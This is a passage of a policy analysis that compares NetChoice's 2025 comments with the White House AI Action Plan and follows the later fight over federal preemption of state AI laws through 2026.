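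The law also restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, starting with the 2025 tax year. Small firms could apply the change retroactively to 2022. Companies must still write off research abroad over 15 years. They generally must still write off data center buildings over decades, because the law's new write-off for buildings is meant for factories.

Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the equipment and research provisions would together cost roughly $500 billion over ten years. Little of that is specific to AI, because nearly any business that buys equipment or does research can take the deductions.

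NetChoice can take little credit for the return of full expensing. It had been a Republican priority since the 2017 law began to phase it out, and in his address to Congress on 4 March 2025, ten days before Hedger filed the comments, Trump promised to bring it back.

The plan did not endorse the national privacy law that NetChoice requested, and Congress did not pass one. The plan mentions privacy mainly in connection with government and scientific data. It describes its contents as recommendations "that this Administration can deliver", and a privacy law that overrides state laws needs Congress. That may explain the omission, although the plan could have endorsed the idea in a sentence.

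In July 2022 a House committee approved a federal privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in the same committee in 2024. The two hardest questions both times were how much state law to override and whether individuals could sue, and NetChoice has firm positions on both. A House working group began a new attempt in February 2025, and Hedger was still asking for a privacy law that October.

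### Existing law, and what NetChoice left out

The plan leaves agencies to deal with AI in their own fields, the sectoral approach Hedger recommended, and does not propose a new AI regulator or a general AI law. For example, it suggests that the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission set up "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try out AI products under a regulator's supervision. It also calls for NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, to help agencies test whether AI systems comply with existing law.

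Hedger asked the government to enforce existing law, but the plan puts much more effort into trimming it. It directs every agency to find rules and guidance that needlessly hinder AI and to revise or repeal them. It also calls for a review of FTC orders, with a similar aim. Hedger had cited the FTC's actions against companies that made false claims about AI as evidence that current law already protects consumers. In December 2025 the FTC, citing the plan, set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. One dropped order does not mean the FTC has stopped policing AI, but it does show that existing law protects people only as far as the officials in charge choose to apply it.

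The plan departs from Hedger more openly on deepfakes. He thought existing law largely covered them. Trump had since signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a new law against sexual deepfakes made without consent, and the plan says "additional action is needed", particularly to keep fake evidence out of court. It suggests turning a NIST program that evaluates deepfake detectors into a formal benchmark, which could test claims like the 99% accuracy figure that Hedger took from a vendor.

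Large parts of the plan concern subjects that the submission never raised:

- **Export controls.** The plan calls for tighter enforcement of limits on selling advanced chips to rivals, possibly using features in the chips that reveal where they are. It also calls for new controls on parts for chip-making machines.
- **Open-weight models.** These are AI models that anyone can download and modify. The plan encourages them as useful to startups and researchers, and as a way to spread American technology abroad.
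- **Model evaluations.** A center at NIST is to work with developers to test the most advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological weapons.
- **Biosecurity.** Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The plan asks for enforcement, because it considers voluntary promises inadequate.

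Hedger wrote that his list was not comprehensive and pointed officials to his members' comments, so these omissions do not mean NetChoice opposed the measures. But they do make the overlap look small. Nearly all of it falls under three of the plan's 30 headings, on red tape, permits and evaluations. The biosecurity and evaluation items are hard to reconcile with permissionless innovation because they are precautions against disasters that have not happened. The evaluations don't require a developer to wait for approval before releasing a model, but the DNA rule would impose a duty on laboratories.

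### NetChoice's reaction and the question of cause

NetChoice welcomed the plan despite its omissions. In a statement on 23 July, Hedger called the difference between Trump and Biden "effectively night and day" and praised the focus on cutting red tape, producing more energy and exporting American AI. NetChoice also welcomed the FTC review as a defense against a "radical progressive antitrust agenda", although the plan's passage on the review does not mention antitrust. The statement does not mention merger filings, a privacy law or full expensing, the three requests missing from the plan.

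Many others also praised the plan, including the chip designer Arm, the software company Box and the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives. Their statements are collected by the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents. The Roundtable singled out infrastructure and permits, which were also among the parts NetChoice liked most.

The matches show that the White House and NetChoice agreed, but not that NetChoice changed anyone's mind. Distinctive shared wording would be better evidence of borrowing, but the plan contains neither "permissionless innovation" nor "regulatory humility", the two phrases central to Hedger's argument, though NetChoice praised it for "embracing regulatory humility". Officials could still have taken an idea from NetChoice and put it in their own words.

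Timing helps rule out some claims of influence. Before NetChoice filed, Trump had promised full expensing, the Chamber had sued over the merger form, and the Justice Department had dropped its demand that Google give up its stake in Anthropic. The strongest case for influence is the revocation of Order 14141. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders on his first day back in office but did not revoke that one until July, four months after Hedger asked him to replace it. But officials who opposed climate rules and wanted faster construction had their own reasons to end it. Showing that NetChoice changed the decision would require drafts, emails or an account from someone involved.

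## State AI laws in the plan and in NetChoice's later filings

Several commenters asked the White House to act on state AI laws, and the plan addressed the subject. NetChoice made no such request, but its position changed over the following months. That change and the other commenters' requests give some idea of where this part of the plan came from.

### What other groups asked for

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wanted relief from 781 state AI bills. OpenAI (2025) put federal preemption of state laws first among its proposals and presented it as a trade. AI companies would voluntarily share information about their models' abilities and risks through a single office in the Commerce Department, and would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of "frontier" (most advanced) models. OpenAI cited SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September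 2024, as an example. A state law on AI in hiring would probably have remained in force under this kind of preemption. OpenAI noted in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

TechNet, a trade association that outspends NetChoice on lobbying, filed its comments three days before NetChoice did. TechNet (2025) asked for federal guardrails that would preempt restrictive state rules and, until national standards existed, a moratorium on state laws about the development of frontier models. Under its proposal, states could still regulate risky consumer uses of AI where existing law left a clear gap.

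Americans for Prosperity (2025), a free-market advocacy group, counted more than 800 state AI proposals by mid-March, or about 11 a day. It urged the White House to push for a moratorium as a "learning period" for Congress and federal regulators, but did not specify which rules the moratorium would stop. The group cited as a precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily kept states from taxing internet access. Congress made that ban permanent in 2016.

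The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) opened its letter much as NetChoice did, by arguing that existing law already covers many uses of AI and that officials should look for specific gaps. The opening does not mention state AI laws, but by June, Richards (2025), a policy director at the Chamber, was defending a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them.

Google and the Business Roundtable also asked for preemption, according to a roundup of the comments by Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Google wanted preemption of state laws that affect frontier models and, in the same passage, asked for a national approach to privacy. Google is a NetChoice member, so a major member was asking for preemption on both AI and privacy while NetChoice asked for only one of the two.

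NetChoice has not explained the omission. The need for an act of Congress can't have been the obstacle, because the privacy law and the tax changes needed one too. Hedger may have left the subject to members such as Google, since he pointed officials to their comments. He may also have seen little chance of success in March, two months before a House committee added a moratorium to a bill. Criticizing state laws would also have been awkward, because he was citing state consumer protection and civil rights laws to show that AI was already regulated. He could still have distinguished general state laws from laws written for AI, as NetChoice later did.

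### The plan's provisions

The plan deals with state laws in its first policy section, on red tape. It gives federal officials two instructions, which appear in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy of the document:

- **Funding.** The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, should work with agencies that have discretionary money for AI, meaning money they have some freedom to award as they choose. The agencies should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules may make the award less effective.
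- **Communications law.** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, should evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work under the Communications Act of 1934.

Under the same section, the federal government should also leave states free to pass "prudent laws" that do not hold back innovation too much. The section does not define "prudent" or "burdensome", so a state legislator could not tell from the plan whether a bill would cost the state money.

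The funding instruction would not cancel any state law. If a federal agency denied Colorado an AI grant because of the state's 2024 act on high-risk systems, the state's attorney general could still enforce the act once it took effect, and a bank in Denver would still have to comply. Companies would benefit only if Colorado changed the law to win the money back. The agency would also need legal authority to deny a grant for that reason, because Congress controls federal spending.

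The plan asked the FCC only for an evaluation, though this could in principle lead to preemption by regulation. But the Communications Act covers communication by wire and radio, and a state law on AI in hiring, for example, has little to do with either.

American Action Forum noted that the plan does not directly call for preemption. *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described provisions in this part of the plan as an attempt to make states less willing to regulate. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* accused the administration of "flirting with back-door preemption". This complaint is compatible with American Action Forum's reading, because a state can abandon a bill to protect its grants even if no federal law requires it to.

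At the plan's launch, Trump went further than the plan itself and called for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states regulating", according to Crenshaw, who runs the Chamber's technology program. Crenshaw argues that a company doing business nationwide has to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so one legislature can in effect regulate the whole country. According to American Action Forum's summary, critics of preemption reply that Congress moves slowly and that blocking the states without a federal replacement would leave people unprotected. They also think states can test different rules and copy the ones that work.

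Crenshaw also pointed to the more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. Bill counts are a poor measure of the burden, because most bills never become law and many that do are narrow. Two strict, incompatible laws in large states would burden a developer more than dozens of laws on topics such as how state agencies use chatbots.

### NetChoice takes up the issue

The House Energy and Commerce Committee had put the ten-year moratorium into that year's budget bill. The bill was moving through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Provisions that have little to do with the budget can't be passed this way, so Senate Republicans made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. States that wanted a share of a new infrastructure fund would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

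In an undated letter, NetChoice urged senators to support the moratorium, which it called a "temporary pause". After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, cleared the provision in June, NetChoice released a statement titled *Senate: Keep AI Leadership American and Stop the Red Tape Patchwork*. In it, NetChoice warned of "more than 1000 regulations", apparently counting bills as laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted for removal after a compromise with another Republican collapsed.

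NetChoice gave a more detailed account of its objections in September, when the Justice Department asked which state laws harm interstate commerce. NetChoice (2025) listed four "most problematic" AI measures:

| Measure | Status when NetChoice wrote |
|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | Enacted, but not due to take effect until June 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed by the legislature, not yet signed |
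| California's SB 53 | Awaiting the governor's signature |
| New Jersey's guidance on algorithmic discrimination | In use, but an interpretation of an existing law |

None of the four was a new AI law already in force, so NetChoice was warning mostly about future conflicts. That was reasonable, since the governors of California and New York signed their states' bills before the end of the year.

NetChoice's best example of conflicting state laws was partly wrong. The example was a company whose hiring software would face impact assessments in Colorado, bias audits under New York's RAISE Act, and liability for discriminatory effects in New Jersey. The RAISE Act is about the safety of frontier models and does not require audits of hiring software.

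The New Jersey entry is also hard to reconcile with Hedger's reliance on state civil rights laws in March. New Jersey's guidance applied such a law to automated decisions, and NetChoice later objected to that guidance. In the same filing, NetChoice promised that a federal moratorium would leave existing state anti-discrimination laws in place, which would appear to include New Jersey's.

On 27 October 2025 Hedger answered OSTP's second request for comments, on federal rules that hold AI back. He repeated three of the earlier policy requests, on antitrust, merger filings and privacy, but no longer listed the other three separately. Trump and Congress had by then granted two of those, on data centers and taxes. The argument about existing law still appeared in passages on other subjects.

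Hedger now also praised the plan for recognizing the danger of a "50-state patchwork of AI laws" and for "prioritizing a consistent, light-touch national framework". The first description is roughly right, but the second fits Trump's launch speech better than the plan, which contains no framework to replace state AI laws.

Hedger's most original suggestion was to reduce fragmentation "in the absence of a moratorium" by editing the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. Under the plan, NIST was to remove the guide's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Hedger pointed out that some states build on the guide. Colorado, for instance, requires companies that use high-risk systems to have a risk management program that considers it, and gives companies that comply with it a defense in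 enforcement cases. Editing the guide could therefore change what several states expect of companies without a vote in Congress.

Deleting a few terms from the guide would not achieve much by itself. It would not change Colorado's own definition of discrimination, and a state that disliked the new version could stop referring to it. Hedger's evidence was also partly out of date. He quoted a law firm's article from 11 September 2024 that listed California's SB 1047 among the laws relying on NIST guidance, but Newsom vetoed the bill later that month. Nor was the industry united in wanting the guide rewritten. TechNet had told the White House in March that the guide was "strong and forward-looking" and a good model for future rules.

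### Executive Order 14365 and the proposals of 2026

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order reused both of the plan's tools, telling agencies to attach conditions to some federal funds and the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. It also added more aggressive measures, requiring the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The FTC had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make AI companies alter truthful outputs.

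NetChoice applauded the order the same day and called the federal government "the appropriate regulator" for AI tools. The Chamber of Commerce also praised it but said Congress still had to act. In January 2026, a coalition letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asked Congress for a limited period of preemption while it worked out a lasting national framework.

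The White House sent Congress a three-page proposal of its own in March. It asked lawmakers to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to leave AI to existing agencies and industry standards, according to ESG Dive, a trade news site. A speaker on a podcast from Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, described it as very broad preemption with "very little in the way of federal policy", the combination that critics of the 2025 plan had feared.

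A draft House bill offered more in exchange for preemption. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours, despite Trahan's sponsorship.

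The FTC published its proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026. The FTC's theory is that a state law requiring a company to change a model's truthful answers forces the company to deceive its customers. Federal law forbids such deception and so, under this theory, preempts the state law.

NetChoice supported the goal but did not think the statement could achieve it. In its comment of 31 July, NetChoice (2026) wrote that guidance "cannot substitute for true legal preemption". The FTC had not adopted the statement through the formal process for making regulations, so the statement would not bind courts or anyone else. The FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's view of its own powers. A company that broke a state law could not rely on the FTC's statement as a defense, but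 if it obeyed the state law, the FTC might accuse it of deception.

NetChoice found support for this in the Justice Department's own behavior. In April xAI had sued Colorado over its 2024 act, and the department joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that the act violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments and did not mention preemption. That is suggestive, though the FTC had not yet published its theory, so the department had little to cite. (NetChoice calls xAI a member in this comment, which settles a question that its January roster left open.)

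The draft also posed a more direct risk to NetChoice's members, because a company that advertised its chatbot as accurate could face legal trouble for shaping the answers in undisclosed ways, even for safety. NetChoice asked the FTC to exempt good-faith safety measures, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack, and to protect companies complying with state law. It also wanted the FTC to use its power to study industries and report to Congress, and to recommend a national standard and an express preemption clause in that report.

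NetChoice had come close to the legal position of EPIC, its regular opponent. EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025 and argues that neither a president nor an agency can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But NetChoice wants Congress to enact the preemption that agencies can't impose, while EPIC defends the state laws.

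By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law preempting state AI laws, and Democrats had won control of both houses starting in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the election but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. That standard may be stricter than the one NetChoice has in mind.

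### What the comments show about influence

The plan's passage on state laws can't have come from NetChoice's submission, which did not mention the subject. OpenAI, Google, TechNet and Americans for Prosperity are more likely sources, but the plan gave them much less than they wanted, and none of the four had proposed steering grants away from states with burdensome laws, as the plan does. The closest model is the Senate's version of the moratorium, which also used federal money to put pressure on states and had failed three weeks before the plan came out. Officials probably took more from that fight in Congress than from the comments they received in March.

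Groups that liked the plan quickly saw their own ideas in it. In August 2025, Richards wrote that many core principles of the Chamber's March letter were "reflected in the final plan". Most of the organizations that had asked for light regulation could have said the same of their own proposals.

Larger studies of the comments don't rely on what the commenters say about themselves. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations from all 10,068 responses and put them in a searchable database. By its count, about 93% of the responses came from individuals, which leaves roughly 750 from organizations. A simple tally of topics would therefore mostly measure what individuals wrote about and reveal little about trade associations.

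Two academic papers analyzed the comments by type of commenter. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka combined close reading with automated text analysis and found that companies broadly favored American leadership and light regulation. In *Whose Voice Counts?* (2026), Karakanta and six co-authors used topic modeling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They compared the main topics in comments from academics, individuals and companies with those in the plan.

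This kind of comparison can show whose concerns appear in the plan, but not why they appear there. The administration already favored light regulation, so its plan would probably have resembled the companies' comments even if officials had read none of them.

On state AI laws, NetChoice seems to have mostly followed federal policymakers. It backed the moratorium after a House committee had written one, and in October it quoted the plan's criticism of "burdensome" state rules to support its own request to revise the NIST guide. In the same filing, it asked for Biden's limits on AI chip exports to be replaced, another subject that the plan had covered and NetChoice's March submission had not.
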